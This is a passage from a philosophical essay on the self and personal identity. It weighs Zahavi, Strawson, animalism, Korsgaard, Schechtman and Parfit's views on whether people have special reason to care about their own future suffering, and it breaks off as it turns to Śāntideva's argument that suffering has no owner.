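Zahavi also imagines two clones whose bodies and minds are exactly alike. An outside observer would find for-me-ness in both streams of experience, so could not use it to tell them apart. But if I am one of the clones, only my own experiences are given to me, so I could never confuse the two. Zahavi concludes that this difference between subjects remains even if we give up the idea of a soul.

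In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson tries to answer several objections from Garfield, including one to an argument Thompson adapted from the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dignāga. The argument is that when I remember yesterday's blue sky, I also remember seeing it. I can remember only what I experienced, so I must have been aware of my seeing at the time. Garfield objects that memory constructs the past and doesn't simply retrieve it. Thompson replies that the construction uses traces of the original experience, including how it felt. That may be so, but his argument works only if the memory of seeing is accurate, and I could be adding that part when I remember the sky today.

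The philosopher Marie Guillot raises a more troublesome objection, which Zahavi discusses in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*. A woman in pain is aware of the pain, but it doesn't follow that she is aware of herself, still less of owning the pain. Zahavi answers that there would be a gap between awareness of the pain and awareness of herself only if the subject and the experience were two different things. On his view, the self just is the way the experience is present to her.

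This closes the gap, but it leaves little for a Buddhist to deny. Georges Dreyfus, a scholar of Buddhism, accepts that experiences are aware of themselves and unified at any one moment. He denies only that anything endures from childhood to adulthood. Zahavi concedes that much of the dispute is verbal. He keeps the word "self" because he thinks it is less misleading than calling experiences impersonal or unowned, and because he thinks convention cannot settle whether there are one or two streams of consciousness. In *Being You — Or Not* (2024), he argues that Garfield cannot make sense of meeting another person, a "you", after denying that there are selves. But Garfield accepts that there are persons, so he would say that a "you" is another person. He also thinks that we become aware of ourselves through being aware of others.

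### A witness without an owner

Albahari agrees that experiences appear to a subject, but she denies that this makes the subject a self. As Zahavi explains her view, a thought can be mine because it appears to me as it does to nobody else, or because I also take it to be part of who I am. In depersonalisation, thoughts still appear to the patient alone but no longer feel like the patient's own.

Albahari thinks the sense of being a self comes from taking thoughts, feelings and a body to be one's own. Doing this repeatedly creates a felt boundary between what is me and what isn't. The self then seems to have produced the thoughts, even though the thoughts helped to produce it. If the boundary disappeared, as she believes it does in enlightenment, there would still be a unified, unbroken awareness that belongs to no one, which she calls "witness-consciousness".

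Zahavi points out that this witness is unchanging and independent of what it observes, which is more than he claims for the self. He suggests that Albahari may be committed to a more robust self than many of the self's defenders. That seems fair, since her witness resembles the unseen seer of the Upaniṣads more than anything in Vasubandhu. She could still be right that people cling and suffer because of the boundary, not the witness. But an ownerless witness gives me no special reason to worry about my own old age, because no future belongs to it more than any other.

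### Reports of experience with no "I"

Some people describe states in which even the bare sense of a subject seems to be missing. Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, quotes Philip Sullivan, a psychiatrist who injured his head in a car accident and later recalled something like awareness that "had no I as its subject and no content as its object". People who have taken fast-acting psychedelics describe similar states, as do some experienced meditators.

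Coseru argues that reports of experience without a subject do not show that anyone has had such an experience. Someone must have lived through a state to report it, so the report presupposes a subject. He accepts that people can lose their sense of time, place, agency and personal history, but he thinks the experience is still present to them. He also suspects that meditators' beliefs influence how they describe their experiences. One practitioner of transcendental meditation said that he had recognised pure consciousness as the essence of his own self.

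Coseru treats a symptom of schizophrenia in the same way. Some patients say that certain thoughts in their minds are not theirs and that someone else put them there. He replies that these thoughts feel alien precisely because they occur in the patient's own stream of consciousness.

Metzinger warns against concluding that something is impossible because we can't imagine it. Coseru's point about reporting is also weaker than it looks, because Sullivan's brain could have stored traces of an episode in which nothing seemed to be his, and after recovering he could have remembered it as something that had happened to him. Vasubandhu's account of memory would allow this.

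But the reports don't refute Zahavi either. He says for-me-ness is so familiar that people tend to overlook it, so someone could have it and later sincerely deny it. It is hard to see what report he would accept as evidence against his view. If he would accept none, his claim that every experience is given to someone is closer to a definition of experience than to a discovery about it.

### How long the subject lasts

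The British philosopher Galen Strawson agrees that there cannot be an experience without someone who has it, but he thinks this someone exists only briefly. He starts from the ordinary feeling of being a self, and Barma (2014), in *The Self Illusion*, quotes his list of what it includes. I seem to be a subject of experience, a thing, mental, and single at any given time. I also seem to persist across gaps in experience, to act, and to have a personality. Strawson thinks only the first four are essential to being a self. On his view, a self lasts as long as an unbroken stretch of experience, which may be only a few seconds, and a human being contains a great many selves in succession, like pearls on a string.

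Zahavi objects that if selves are as short-lived as Strawson claims, my present self is related to tomorrow's self as I am related to a stranger, which he finds absurd. Strawson can reject the comparison because the successive subjects in one brain share memories, intentions and a character, and strangers do not. But these links make up Parfit's Relation R. If they are why I should care about tomorrow's self, the explanation doesn't depend on the subject itself.

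Zahavi's own minimal self can last longer. He points out that we could not hear a melody if each moment of consciousness were cut off from the one before, so even the unity of a single moment must last a little while. This argument covers only seconds. For longer periods, he says that any experience I live through is mine by definition, whenever it occurs, so dreamless sleep does not threaten my identity. He also finds it radically counter-intuitive that a stream of consciousness could begin as mine and end as someone else's.

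The definition makes a future pain mine if I experience it, but it doesn't settle whether I will be the one who does. Every future pain, including a stranger's, will have for-me-ness for whoever feels it. In Parfit's division case, both people who wake up will have experiences with for-me-ness, but that doesn't settle whether either of them is the patient. Zahavi accepts that the minimal self cannot answer every question about persistence. For example, it cannot explain why a decision that shaped a man's career was his if he has forgotten making it. Zahavi therefore adds thicker selves based on a person's values, life story and social ties. Concern for one's distant future would have to rest on one of these, or on something else.

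### Living animals

Eric Olson and the British philosopher Paul Snowdon look for the self outside experience. They defend animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this fits the natural thought that I was once a fetus and could end up in a permanent vegetative state. Neither a fetus nor a patient in that state has memories or plans. If I can exist in both conditions, my survival cannot depend on my psychology. It depends on whether the same organism is still alive.

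Olson's main argument starts with the human animal sitting in your chair. It has a healthy brain, so it can think. You are the only thinker in the chair, so you are that animal. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why an animal with a healthy brain can't think, or else accept that two thinkers are sitting there with the same thoughts. If there are two, it is unclear how you could know which one you are.

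Parfit replied in *We Are Not Human Beings* (2012) that the human animal thinks only in the sense that it has a part that thinks. He identifies you with that part, roughly the conscious part of the brain, so you and the animal are not two independent thinkers. This answer is coherent, but it implies that, strictly speaking, you weigh no more than your brain.

A Buddhist might instead say that an animal, like a chariot, is only a name for parts. Thompson thinks this is a bad comparison because an organism constantly replaces its own material while keeping itself going as an individual, so its unity doesn't depend on how we talk. Buddhists can answer that everything with parts exists only by convention. But then, as Thompson says, their case rests on a general and disputed theory about wholes rather than on anything specific to persons.

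The transplant cases are harder for animalists. If surgeons moved my cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into another body, most people would agree with Parfit that I would wake up there. Animalists have to say that I would stay behind in a vegetative state.

David DeGrazia, who defends the biological view (animalism), admits that the cerebrum transplant is a problem for it. He replies that in the world as we know it, an organism is hardly ever separated from its psychology. Olson suggests that our reaction to the transplant shows whom we care about rather than who we are. I could have good reason to care about the person with my cerebrum as I care about myself, even though he isn't me. This defends animalism by accepting Parfit's main claim, that identity is not what matters in survival.

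The organism easily lasts long enough to ground concern for a distant future. It survives amnesia, coma and dementia, and if I live to be eighty, it will still exist. The transplant case suggests that this isn't why I should care about that future, but Bernard Williams's story of a man who dreads being tortured after he loses his memories suggests that it is. People who fear being in pain when they have dementia seem to feel the same way, and animalism makes better sense of their fear than a view based on memory and plans.

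### One body and one life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard supposes for the sake of argument that Parfit is right about the metaphysics. She first asks why you think of yourself as one person even at a single moment, when you may be reading, tapping your foot and feeling thirsty, and some of your desires conflict. She answers that you have to act and have only one body to act with. One split-brain patient tried to push his wife away with one hand while he reached out to embrace her with the other. If your hemispheres gave your limbs contradictory orders like this, neither hemisphere would get anything done until they agreed.

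She adds that people who deliberate look for reasons to act on one desire and not another, rather than just waiting to see which is strongest, and they regard the choice as their own. She thinks anyone who has to make a decision must see the situation this way, but that this doesn't require a separate self that does the choosing.

Korsgaard then extends the argument over time, writing that "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Careers and friendships take years, and even looking after one's health makes sense only for someone who expects to be around later. She thinks it is misleading even to imagine a series of agents who occupy one body in turn and need one another's cooperation, because this assumes that the present agent already has reasons independent of the later ones. A woman training to be a doctor can't describe what she is doing today without mentioning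 the doctor she intends to become.

Parfit compared a person to a nation, but Korsgaard prefers the comparison to a state, which can act because it has a constitution and a procedure for making decisions. People who share a territory urgently need to form a state, even though no hidden entity underlies it. She accepts that groups can also be agents, and that with different technology the basic unit of agency might not be a single human body.

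Korsgaard's view also changes which psychological links matter most. Parfit counts a belief that merely persists from childhood as a link between a person's earlier and later life. Korsgaard gives more weight to beliefs and desires that the person has thought about and endorsed. She also thinks someone can change enormously and remain the same person if the changes come from their own choices, but not if a surgeon imposes them. This would explain why stories about mad surgeons are so unsettling.

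Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that Kantian replies like this one fail. One worry is that needing to regard myself as a single agent doesn't make me one. Korsgaard would say that Parfit's argument has a gap too, because he assumes that facts about identity determine which future desires should count for me now. She is right to ask him for an argument that gets from what is the case to what I ought to do.

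A more serious difficulty is that her reasons come from a person's plans, so they extend only as far as those plans do, which may be forty years for one person and a few months for another. They explain why I should avoid a pain that would interrupt my work, but not why I should care about a pain I will feel when all my present projects are over. Korsgaard notices that pain is a special case. She writes that physical pains seem to have less to do with who we are than almost anything else in our minds, and that our fear of them shows how strongly we identify with the animals we also are. So she returns to the organism to explain the fear of future pain, which is what Parfit's critics most want to justify.

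### Living by a story

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman, another American philosopher, asks what makes particular actions, experiences and desires part of a person's life. She thinks most theories of identity begin with the wrong question, which is what makes someone the same person at two different times. She answers her own question by arguing that people make these things part of their lives by understanding them as episodes in a continuing story. The story is mostly implicit in what a person expects and how they interpret events. For example, a man whose father died of a heart attack may take a twinge in his chest as the start of the heart attack he has long expected.

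Schechtman sets two limits on these stories. People must be able to explain parts of their story when asked, and the story must broadly fit the facts. The second limit is meant to stop people from making up who they are, so a man who sincerely believes he is Napoleon does not become Napoleon. However, the experiments on confabulation suggest that small errors are common in everyone's account of themselves.

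On this view, people naturally care about their distant future because it is already part of their story. But an infant has no story yet, and someone with severe dementia may have lost theirs. Schechtman broadened her view in *Staying Alive* (2014), arguing that the unity of a life also depends on the body and on how other people treat someone. So a family that cares for a grandmother with dementia can help her continue as the same person.

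Zahavi and Shaun Gallagher, whom Barma quotes, hold that a story cannot be the most basic kind of self, because my experiences must already be given as mine before I can worry about how they fit together. They seem right that this for-me-ness comes first in the order of explanation. But it does not unify a whole life, so their argument is no objection to someone who only wants to know what does.

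Galen Strawson attacked narrative views in *Against Narrativity* (2004), rejecting both the claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories and the claim that they ought to. Some people, whom he calls Diachronic, feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. Others, including Strawson himself, are Episodic and have no such feeling. He knows that he has a past as a human being, and he remembers some of it from the inside. But when he thinks of himself as a self, it doesn't seem to him that *he* was there, and his life doesn't strike him as a story. He thinks Episodic people can live perfectly good lives.

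Strawson's evidence comes mainly from his own experience and his reading of other writers, so it is a poor guide to how common people who don't live by a story are. But if he describes himself correctly, he is a counterexample to the claim that everyone lives by one. Schechtman replied that her view requires less than he supposes. Strawson knows that he must pay the debts he ran up last year, and he can keep track of a single life without feeling close to its more distant parts.

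That reply makes the narrative view more plausible by requiring the story to include less. Strawson's story now contains little more than his knowledge that he is the same human being who borrowed the money, and an animalist could account for that just as well. If concern for the distant future depends instead on feeling that it belongs to my story, Episodic people lack that basis for concern. It also seems wrong that I could lose my reason to save for old age just by leaving old age out of my story.

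### Facts and words

Some of these disagreements would disappear if everyone used "self" in the same way. Zahavi and Dreyfus both accept subjectivity but differ about whether to call it a self. Similarly, Garfield says that what the narrative theorists call a self is what he calls a person. Albahari's witness would count as a self for anyone who thinks a self must be unchanging, but not for anyone who thinks it must have a boundary.

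Zahavi complains that his critics define the self as something unchanging that language, relationships and great events cannot affect, and then easily refute it. He doubts that ordinary people believe in such a self. Barma replies that Strawson's list of what self-experience includes comes close to what Buddhists deny, so Buddhists are rejecting something that people really feel. Which of them is right depends on how people actually experience themselves, so no definition can settle it. Strawson's own case suggests that people may differ in this.

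Whether people live by stories is another factual question for psychology. Whether an experience could occur without being given to anyone is also factual, unless one side defines "experience" in a way that settles it. Olson thinks that each of us is an animal and Parfit thinks that each of us is a part of one, so they disagree about what we are, not about what to call it.

Korsgaard and Parfit could agree on all the physical and psychological facts, and on what every word means, and still disagree. Parfit thinks that facts about identity and Relation R bear directly on which future people I should care about. Korsgaard thinks that I must first decide what those facts will mean for me, and that I have to decide this as someone who already has a life to lead.

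## Reasons to care about one's own future suffering

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that followers of Hume could not dismiss the question of what reason we have to avoid pain next year, though most people would find it odd. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) imagines an egoist who asks why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. Sidgwick replies that if this is a fair question, it is also fair to ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one later. If the lasting "I" is a fiction and a person is only a series of feelings, Sidgwick asks, why should one part of the series care about another part any more than about a different series?

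Sidgwick then dropped the question because most people see no need for reasons to pursue their own interest. Parfit quotes him as saying that his feelings a year from now should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could predict them equally well. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Buddhist monk, had also asked why people protect their future bodies from pain, as part of an argument that suffering has no owner.

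*Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) explains how Parfit used the same comparison between times and people against egoism. Egoists think it irrational to prefer a small benefit now to a much larger one later. They can defend this by saying that a pain feels just as bad whenever it comes. But a pain also feels just as bad whoever has it, so this defence supports altruism equally well. Egoists need something that connects them to their own future and to nobody else's. A soul might provide that connection, but a reductionist can appeal only to links between mental events.

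### Torture after the memories have gone

A story about torture in Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) makes concern for one's future look much harder to give up. Someone who has me in his power says he will torture me tomorrow. He adds that by then I will have forgotten his warning, and then that I will have forgotten everything I now remember. Next he says that I will have a new set of apparent memories, and finally that these will exactly match another living person's past, because he will copy them from that person's brain.

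The torturer's extra details only give me more to fear. I can imagine waking up after an accident with no memory and in great pain, or going mad and believing that I am George IV, and I would dread both.

Williams recognises that some fears depend on what I will be like. If I am terrified of heights and learn that I will soon be on top of a mountain, I have reason to be afraid, unless I also learn that something will cure my terror first. But physical pain hardly depends on character or belief. No change in my memories would make torture much less nasty, so expecting such a change should not make me less afraid of being tortured.

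By the last stage, almost none of the distinctive psychological links between me and the victim remain, yet the fear still seems right. This is awkward for anyone who thinks Relation R is what justifies concern for the future.

Williams did not think the case settled the matter, because he had first described much the same procedure differently. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that gives each body the other person's memories and character. Afterwards one will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Each has to choose, selfishly, which body gets which. If A asks for the money to go to B's body, the person who wakes up there will remember making that choice and be glad he did. A seems to have gone where his memories went. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, says that imagining the case from the inside supports the view that we go with our bodies, while imagining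 it from the outside supports the view that we go with our psychology.

Williams also could not accept that there might be no answer to whether a future victim will be me. If I know that one of five people, possibly me, will be hurt, I can be partly afraid, because the victim will turn out either to be me or not. If there is no fact about whether the victim will be me, it will not turn out either way, and I can't prepare by expecting an ambivalent sort of pain. Williams said that he was not at all clear which choice would be wise, and found this disturbing. Parfit held that someone who knows all the physical and psychological facts has nothing left to find out, but this doesn't settle whether the victim should be afraid.

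### The Extreme and Moderate Claims

Parfit thought a reductionist could answer Sidgwick in two ways. According to the Extreme Claim, if reductionism is true, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. According to the Moderate Claim, Relation R gives us such a reason.

People on both sides of the debate about souls have accepted the Extreme Claim. Richard Swinburne, who believes in souls, thinks physical and psychological continuity have no value in themselves, so that without a further fact we ought not to mind whether we live or die. John Perry, a reductionist, thinks I have some reason to prevent any stranger's pain, and that learning the pain will be mine gives me no further reason to prevent it unless it would interfere with my present projects.

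Parfit defends the Extreme Claim using his case of a person who divides into two. Before dividing, someone who believes in a further fact might expect to wake up as one of the resulting people, Righty. The other, Lefty, will be exactly like him. But Lefty may tell the woman they both love that he is the original, so Righty could reasonably hope that Lefty dies soon. The believer can therefore say that psychological continuity with Lefty gives him no reason to care about Lefty in the way he cares about himself. If he then learns that there is no further fact, and that ordinary survival never involved anything more than his relation to Lefty, he can consistently conclude that he has no special reason to care about his own future either.

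Parfit had tried to refute the Extreme Claim, but he withdrew his arguments in *Reasons and Persons*. He had pointed out that nobody could plan or even think without psychological continuity. A believer in the further fact can agree and still deny that continuity matters on its own. Parfit had also compared the further fact to the sun and the continuities to a moon visible by day, which may be the brightest thing in the sky once the sun has set. A defender of the Extreme Claim can reply that it is still night, so the continuities may not give us reason to care about our own futures even if nothing else matters more.

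Parfit also rejected an argument based on our concern for our children. We have special reasons to care about them although we are not identical to them, so identity can't be the only relation that justifies special concern. Parfit replied that this doesn't explain why I should care now about what will happen *later* to someone I love. Besides, I don't anticipate my daughter's pain as something I will feel, and perhaps only a further fact could justify anticipating any pain in that way.

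He found the Moderate Claim equally hard to refute. Someone who stops believing in the further fact can also stop believing that only this fact could justify special concern. Nearly everyone has this concern, but that supports neither side, because evolution would have favoured animals that looked after their own futures whether or not they had good reason to.

Chappell leans towards the Moderate Claim. If the idea of a further fact is incoherent, and not just false, it is hard to see what more than Relation R anyone could ask for. Chappell admits that this isn't decisive, since people may still be believing in something impossible when they look forward to an experience. He also warns that if our future selves were entirely new people, killing someone would only prevent a new person from coming into existence, as contraception does. That is a good objection to the view that nobody survives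 from one moment to the next. It is less of a problem for the Extreme Claim, which allows that people survive and denies only that they have a special reason to care about their own future.

### A discount for weaker connections

Parfit could not choose between the two claims, but he thought that even the moderate one refuted a familiar idea of prudence, that a rational person cares equally about every part of their future, apart from differences in how likely things are to happen. He agreed that distance in time is not in itself a reason to care less. But he thought there were two reasons to care about one's own future, psychological connectedness and continuity, and connectedness usually weakens with time. So it can't be irrational for me to care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow.

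Parfit's critics can reply that all of my future is equally mine. Parfit said that this is true but trivial. In one sense of the word, the birds outside his window were as much his relatives as his children were, since he and the birds had a common ancestor. That would not entitle his cousins or the birds to an equal share if he left most of his money to his children.

According to Anomaly, critics often miss that Parfit permits people to care less about pain in their distant future but doesn't require them to. On Parfit's view, a woman who cares as much about her pain at eighty as about her pain tomorrow makes no mistake.

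A simple formula, not Parfit's own, illustrates how the options differ. Let m be the concern I owe to anyone's pain, and let c be my degree of connectedness, from 0 to 1, to the person who will feel it. The weight I give to a future pain is m + (1 − m)c. If m is 0.2, a complete stranger's pain counts a fifth as much to me as my own pain now. A pain next month, with c at 0.9, has a weight of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, and a pain in forty years, with c at 0.3, has a weight of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

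| View | Pain next month (c = 0.9) | Pain in forty years (c = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal concern for all of one's future | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate Claim, with the discount | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Extreme Claim | 0.2 | 0.2 |

By the middle row's figures, I could reasonably accept a pain in forty years that was twice as bad to avoid one next month. The Extreme Claim gives 0.2 for both pains because it leaves me with only the concern I owe to anyone. The formula leaves out continuity, and including it would raise the 0.44.

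Psychologists have tested whether people who feel less connected to their future selves are less patient, but Parfit's claim is about what is reasonable. He supports it by showing that connectedness matters. People would be sorry to lose all their memories, to stop loving the people they now love, or to give up the aims that hold their lives together. These are good reasons to want to stay connected to one's future self, but they don't show that a pain matters less when the connection is weak.

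In *Persons in Prospect*, the American philosopher David Velleman says that Parfit uses the phrase "what matters in survival" for several questions, including what kind of survival is worth wanting and why I should have any first-personal concern for the person who survives. Parfit's examples answer the first question, but justifying the discount requires an answer to the second.

Velleman's own answer to the second question is that I must be able to think of the later or earlier person as "me" without first having to specify who that is. When he was six, Velleman visited the Empire State Building with his grandfather. His memory of the visit shows the scene as the boy saw it, and it is automatically about him because it comes from the boy's experience. When Velleman dreams of being Wittgenstein, by contrast, only an accompanying thought makes the dream about Wittgenstein. He thinks this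 explains why Parfit found it so hard to care about his replica in the Branch-Line Case. Parfit and his replica are very much alike, but no information passes from one mind to the other.

This is a more promising version of the Moderate Claim, since it explains why a future pain can seem to be coming to me and not merely to someone similar. But it has as much trouble with Williams's victim, who will have lost every memory through which he could think of today's frightened person as "me". Williams's point about pain also suggests that the discount is plausible for things whose value depends on what we will want later, but not for pain. A man who loves sailing can sensibly care less about whether he will own a boat at eighty, because he may not want one by then, but he has no such reason to care less about arthritis, which will hurt him whatever he wants.

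### The young smoker

Parfit's main example of the discount is a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that it may give him a painful and early death fifty years later. If Parfit is right about connectedness, the boy may not be irrational, though the usual view is that he is a fool. Suppose that smoking gives him 10 units of pleasure now and will cause him 20 units of suffering later, and that c is 0.3. The suffering then counts for 20 × 0.44 = 8.8 to him now, which is less than 10.

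Parfit still thought that great imprudence deserved criticism, but he doubted that calling it "imprudent" would be enough. Few people now take "unchaste" as a criticism, because they no longer think unchastity is wrong, and "imprudent" might also lose its force if people stopped thinking imprudence irrational. So he proposed extending morality to cover conduct that the theory of self-interest can no longer condemn. He argued that great imprudence is morally wrong because, if it would be wrong to inflict some harm on another person, it is also wrong to inflict it on one's own later self.

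Parfit gave two ways to defend the view that it is morally wrong to harm one's future self. The first appeals to an impartial concern for everyone. If a boy's smoking adds 20 units of suffering to the world for the sake of 10 units of pleasure, it is no excuse that he will be the one who suffers. The second holds that a person has special duties to his later self, like a parent's to a child or a doctor's to a patient. Parfit compared future selves to future generations, who can't vote or defend themselves against what people do now.

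The usual objection is that people should be free to take risks with their own lives. But the boy's consent covers the sick man of sixty-five only if the boy is entitled to speak for him, and that is less obvious the weaker the connection between them. Parfit accepted that his view strengthens the case for stopping people from harming themselves, although he also thought that people should learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders often misjudge what counts as a mistake. Chappell adds that if the victim is in effect someone else, forcing the boy to stop might not count as paternalism, because the boy would not be coerced for his own good.

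The first defence doesn't need Parfit's view of persons. Anyone who thinks it wrong to add to the total of suffering can condemn the smoker, even if the boy and the old man have the same soul. The second defence uses the comparison with other people, but that comparison also limits it. Parents have special duties to their children because they are closely related to them, so if the boy's tie to his later self is weak, it isn't clear why his duty to that self should be strong.

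### Whether concern needed a further fact

Much of this assumes that ordinary concern for the future relies on a further fact, so that something has to replace it. Mark Johnston, who defends minimalism, denies this. If, as he thinks, our practices never rested on a theory of persons, then concern for the future is as justified without the further fact as it was with it.

Williams's story gives Johnston some support, because its victim understands each of the torturer's announcements and stays afraid without having to ask himself whether he has a soul. Parfit could reply that many people refuse to enter the Teletransporter even when they know that the replica will be like them in every way, which suggests that they think something further is at stake. But even if they believe this, their concern may not depend on it. People who say that their concern did change are harder for Johnston to explain.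 Parfit, for example, reported that he cared less about his own future after he stopped believing in the further fact. A minimalist can allow for this, but only by saying that Parfit had no need to change.

Susan Wolf, another American philosopher, gave a positive reason for keeping persons at the centre of our concern. Harris (2018) sets out her argument in *Altruism in the charnel ground*. A reductionist still has to decide which collections of mental and physical events to care about. These might last ten seconds, as long as strong psychological connections do, or a whole human life. Wolf chooses whole lives because in them people can develop skills, make works of art and have deep relationships, none of which would fit into ten seconds.

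She also thinks that much would be lost if people cared about one another only as far as Relation R reaches. Parents of a baby would have little interest in the adult the baby will become. Husbands and wives would be committed to each other only as long as neither changed much, whereas part of the value of a marriage is that it lasts through such changes.

Anomaly objects that Wolf criticizes Parfit for a claim he didn't make, that we *should* limit our concern in this way. The objection is correct, but a view that permits a mother to care less about her baby's adult life would still bother most parents.

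Harris reports that Parfit, replying in *Comments* (1986), agreed that we have practical reasons to care about persons but said the concern was still irrational because it comes from a false belief in a further fact. This doesn't answer Wolf, because a concern that begins with a mistake can later turn out to have good reasons behind it, and the reasons she offered don't involve a further fact. Harris makes a similar point on her behalf and adds that Parfit's reply wouldn't apply to most Buddhists either, since they accept persons as a useful way of grouping events.

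Wolf's argument leaves part of Sidgwick's question open. It explains why whole lives are worth caring about, but other people's lives are valuable for the same reasons. Harris suggests Wolf could add that my future self will carry on my projects and friendships, and nobody else will. This gives me a reason to look after him, but, as with Korsgaard's account, the reason hardly applies to a pain that will come after those projects have ended.

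Harris then observes that if we can say everyone's suffering is equally bad, and ask why the practical unity of my life should entitle me to put my own first, we can also ask why having the same soul over time should. Having the same soul as the person who suffers tomorrow doesn't make that person's pain any worse than a stranger's. The existence of a further fact may therefore matter much less to the argument than Parfit or Swinburne supposed.

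Siderits answers Sidgwick without appealing to a soul or Relation R. In his view, the real reason people floss is just that toothache is bad and each of us happens to be well placed to prevent it in one series of events. People think they floss because the future toothache would be theirs, and he argues that teaching them to think of the series as "me" is an efficient way to reduce pain. On this account, though, I should stop favouring my own future whenever I could prevent more pain elsewhere. Harris objects that people have other reasons for thinking of themselves as lasting persons, such as learning an instrument or keeping a friend.

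Harris prefers the Buddhist reply to Wolf that disputes her claim that ordinary lives are rich. It comes from the verses before Śāntideva's argument that suffering has no owner. Those verses describe rich and famous people who have died, lovers whose longing only grows when they are together, and a visit to a field of rotting corpses, which Śāntideva compares to a village full of people who haven't died yet. If everything people pursue is unstable and fails to satisfy them, the practical value Wolf finds in a human life is an illusion too.

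This would be a complete answer if it were true, but it depends on the claim that friendship and art only distract people from death. The fact that friendship and art end is not enough to show this. Even the Buddhist path seems to need some of what Wolf describes, since years of meditation and moral training make sense only for someone who expects the same person to continue them.

### Why "me" should be a reason

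The philosopher Kieran Setiya doubts that anyone has a special reason to care about themselves, and his argument doesn't depend on what persons are made of. *Self Matters* (Guillot and O'Brien, 2023) explains it with a drug trial. In the example, I am one of ten volunteers, and one of us has taken a drug that turns out to be very likely to cause paralysis. I feel sorry for whoever it is. Then I learn that it was me, and I feel dread. The fact that it is *me* seems to be a reason for the dread, apart from any effect on my work or family.

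Setiya asks what this extra reason could be. He thinks I can think of someone as "I" because I have a special way of knowing about that person. I know what I believe, where my limbs are and what I am doing without inferring it or being told. But why should knowing about someone in this direct way give me more reason to care about them? Being human is a reason to care about me, but it is equally a reason to care about the other nine volunteers.

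He thinks people may still love themselves as they love other people, and he does not conclude that they should be indifferent to themselves. Love is reasonable because its object is a human being, and it needs no further reason to go beyond what we owe to strangers. I can love my brother more than I love his neighbour even if the neighbour is no less lovable.

Guillot and O'Brien answer that Setiya has left out action. Besides knowing about myself in a special way, I change myself directly whenever I act. Setiya had considered this and said that it makes me valuable to myself only as a tool for getting things done. They reply that using oneself as a tool is the unusual case. A woman with one paralysed hand might pick it up with the other and press a key with it, but she doesn't use her good hand as a tool in that way when she types. They also think that someone who acts couldn't be wholly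 indifferent to her own state, because that would amount to being indifferent to what she does.

They seem right that agents are not their own instruments. But the direct control they describe is over my present body and mind, and I can't move the hand I will have in forty years. To extend the argument that far, they would have to assume that the future agent is me in whatever way matters, which is the question at issue. Their reply therefore gives me a better reason to care about how I am now than about how I will be at eighty.

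Self-love, as Setiya describes it, reaches further into the future, as love for a child does. His account also fits the fact that people differ in how much they care about their distant futures. Guillot and O'Brien think it doesn't capture the dread in the drug trial, which feels different from fear for someone I love, however much I love them. Parfit noticed the same difference when he wrote that we don't anticipate other people's pain. It is hard to say whether that dread gives me a reason to care about my future pain or only shows how much I already care.

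### Pain and the passage of time

In *So It Goes*, Velleman (2006) considers what this dread does to the person who feels it, and defends the Buddhist idea that the illusion of a lasting self is at the root of human suffering. When he remembers blowing out the candles at his fifth birthday party, he confuses the boy who saw the candles with the man who remembers them, so a single "me" seems to have been wholly present at the party and to be wholly present now. Anticipation similarly makes a single "me" seem wholly present both now and in the future.

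Velleman argues that thinking of oneself as existing whole at each moment also produces the sense that time passes. If all of me exists at nine o'clock and again at ten, then midnight has come closer to me. But if I am spread out through time like a performance of a symphony, a different part of me exists at each moment. The last note is closer to midnight than the first, yet nothing has moved towards midnight. Someone who really experienced life this way would stop feeling that time was running out. As a small piece of evidence, Velleman mentions that people absorbed in a game or a book often lose track of both themselves and the time, and become painfully aware of both when bored.

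This leads Velleman to doubt the comfort Parfit took in escaping his glass tunnel. He doesn't see why being less closely tied to one's own future should be a relief rather than a loss. The movement through the tunnel had distressed Parfit, and Parfit still believed that time passes.

Velleman distinguishes pain from suffering, which he defines as failing to cope with pain. He suspects that people fail to cope because they panic at the thought that the pain will go on and on. Patients can learn to bear pain by attending only to what they feel at the moment. If he is right, a person who no longer felt time passing would still have pain but might not suffer from it. He says he can't argue for this. He also thinks philosophy alone could not stop a person from feeling time pass, and his own belief that no self endures has not done so for him.

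Panic plausibly makes many pains worse. But some pain is so intense that the sufferer can't think about how long it will last, and an injured animal can presumably be in agony without any idea of next week. Most people would call that suffering. Velleman's account also leaves the pain itself worth preventing. A patient who had lost all dread of an operation would still have a good reason to ask for an anaesthetic, although Sidgwick could ask whether this reason differs from the reason to give one to the patient in the next bed.

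## Śāntideva's argument that suffering has no owner

Śāntideva argued that pain is bad and belongs to nobody. On this view, a patient's reason to want an anaesthetic is the same as the reason to give one to the patient in the next bed. He made the argument in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a long Sanskrit poem about how to live as a bodhisattva, someone who has vowed to free all beings from suffering.

Historians know little about Śāntideva. Another Indian author had quoted him by 763, so he probably lived in the late seventh and early eighth centuries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva*, Charles Goodman retells a legend about the poem. The other monks at Nālandā, a monastic university in northern India, thought Śāntideva did nothing but eat, sleep and defecate. To humiliate him, they put him on a throne at a festival and told him to recite something. He began to recite this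 poem, then rose into the air and vanished, and his voice finished it from the sky. The poem later became very popular in Tibet, and the Dalai Lama calls it his favourite religious work.

Priest, Garfield and Jenkins, in *The Śāntideva Passage*, think Śāntideva's poem was a training manual for monks, who probably recited it. The argument is in verses 90 to 103 of the eighth chapter, on meditation. It comes shortly after his description of the field of corpses and soon before an exercise in which readers take another person's point of view and look at their old selves with envy or contempt.

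### The fourteen verses

Śāntideva starts by telling the reader to meditate on how alike people are. He argues that others feel happiness and suffering as we do, so we should protect them as we protect ourselves. A body has many parts, but we look after it as one thing, and he thinks we should look after the world the same way (verses 90–91).

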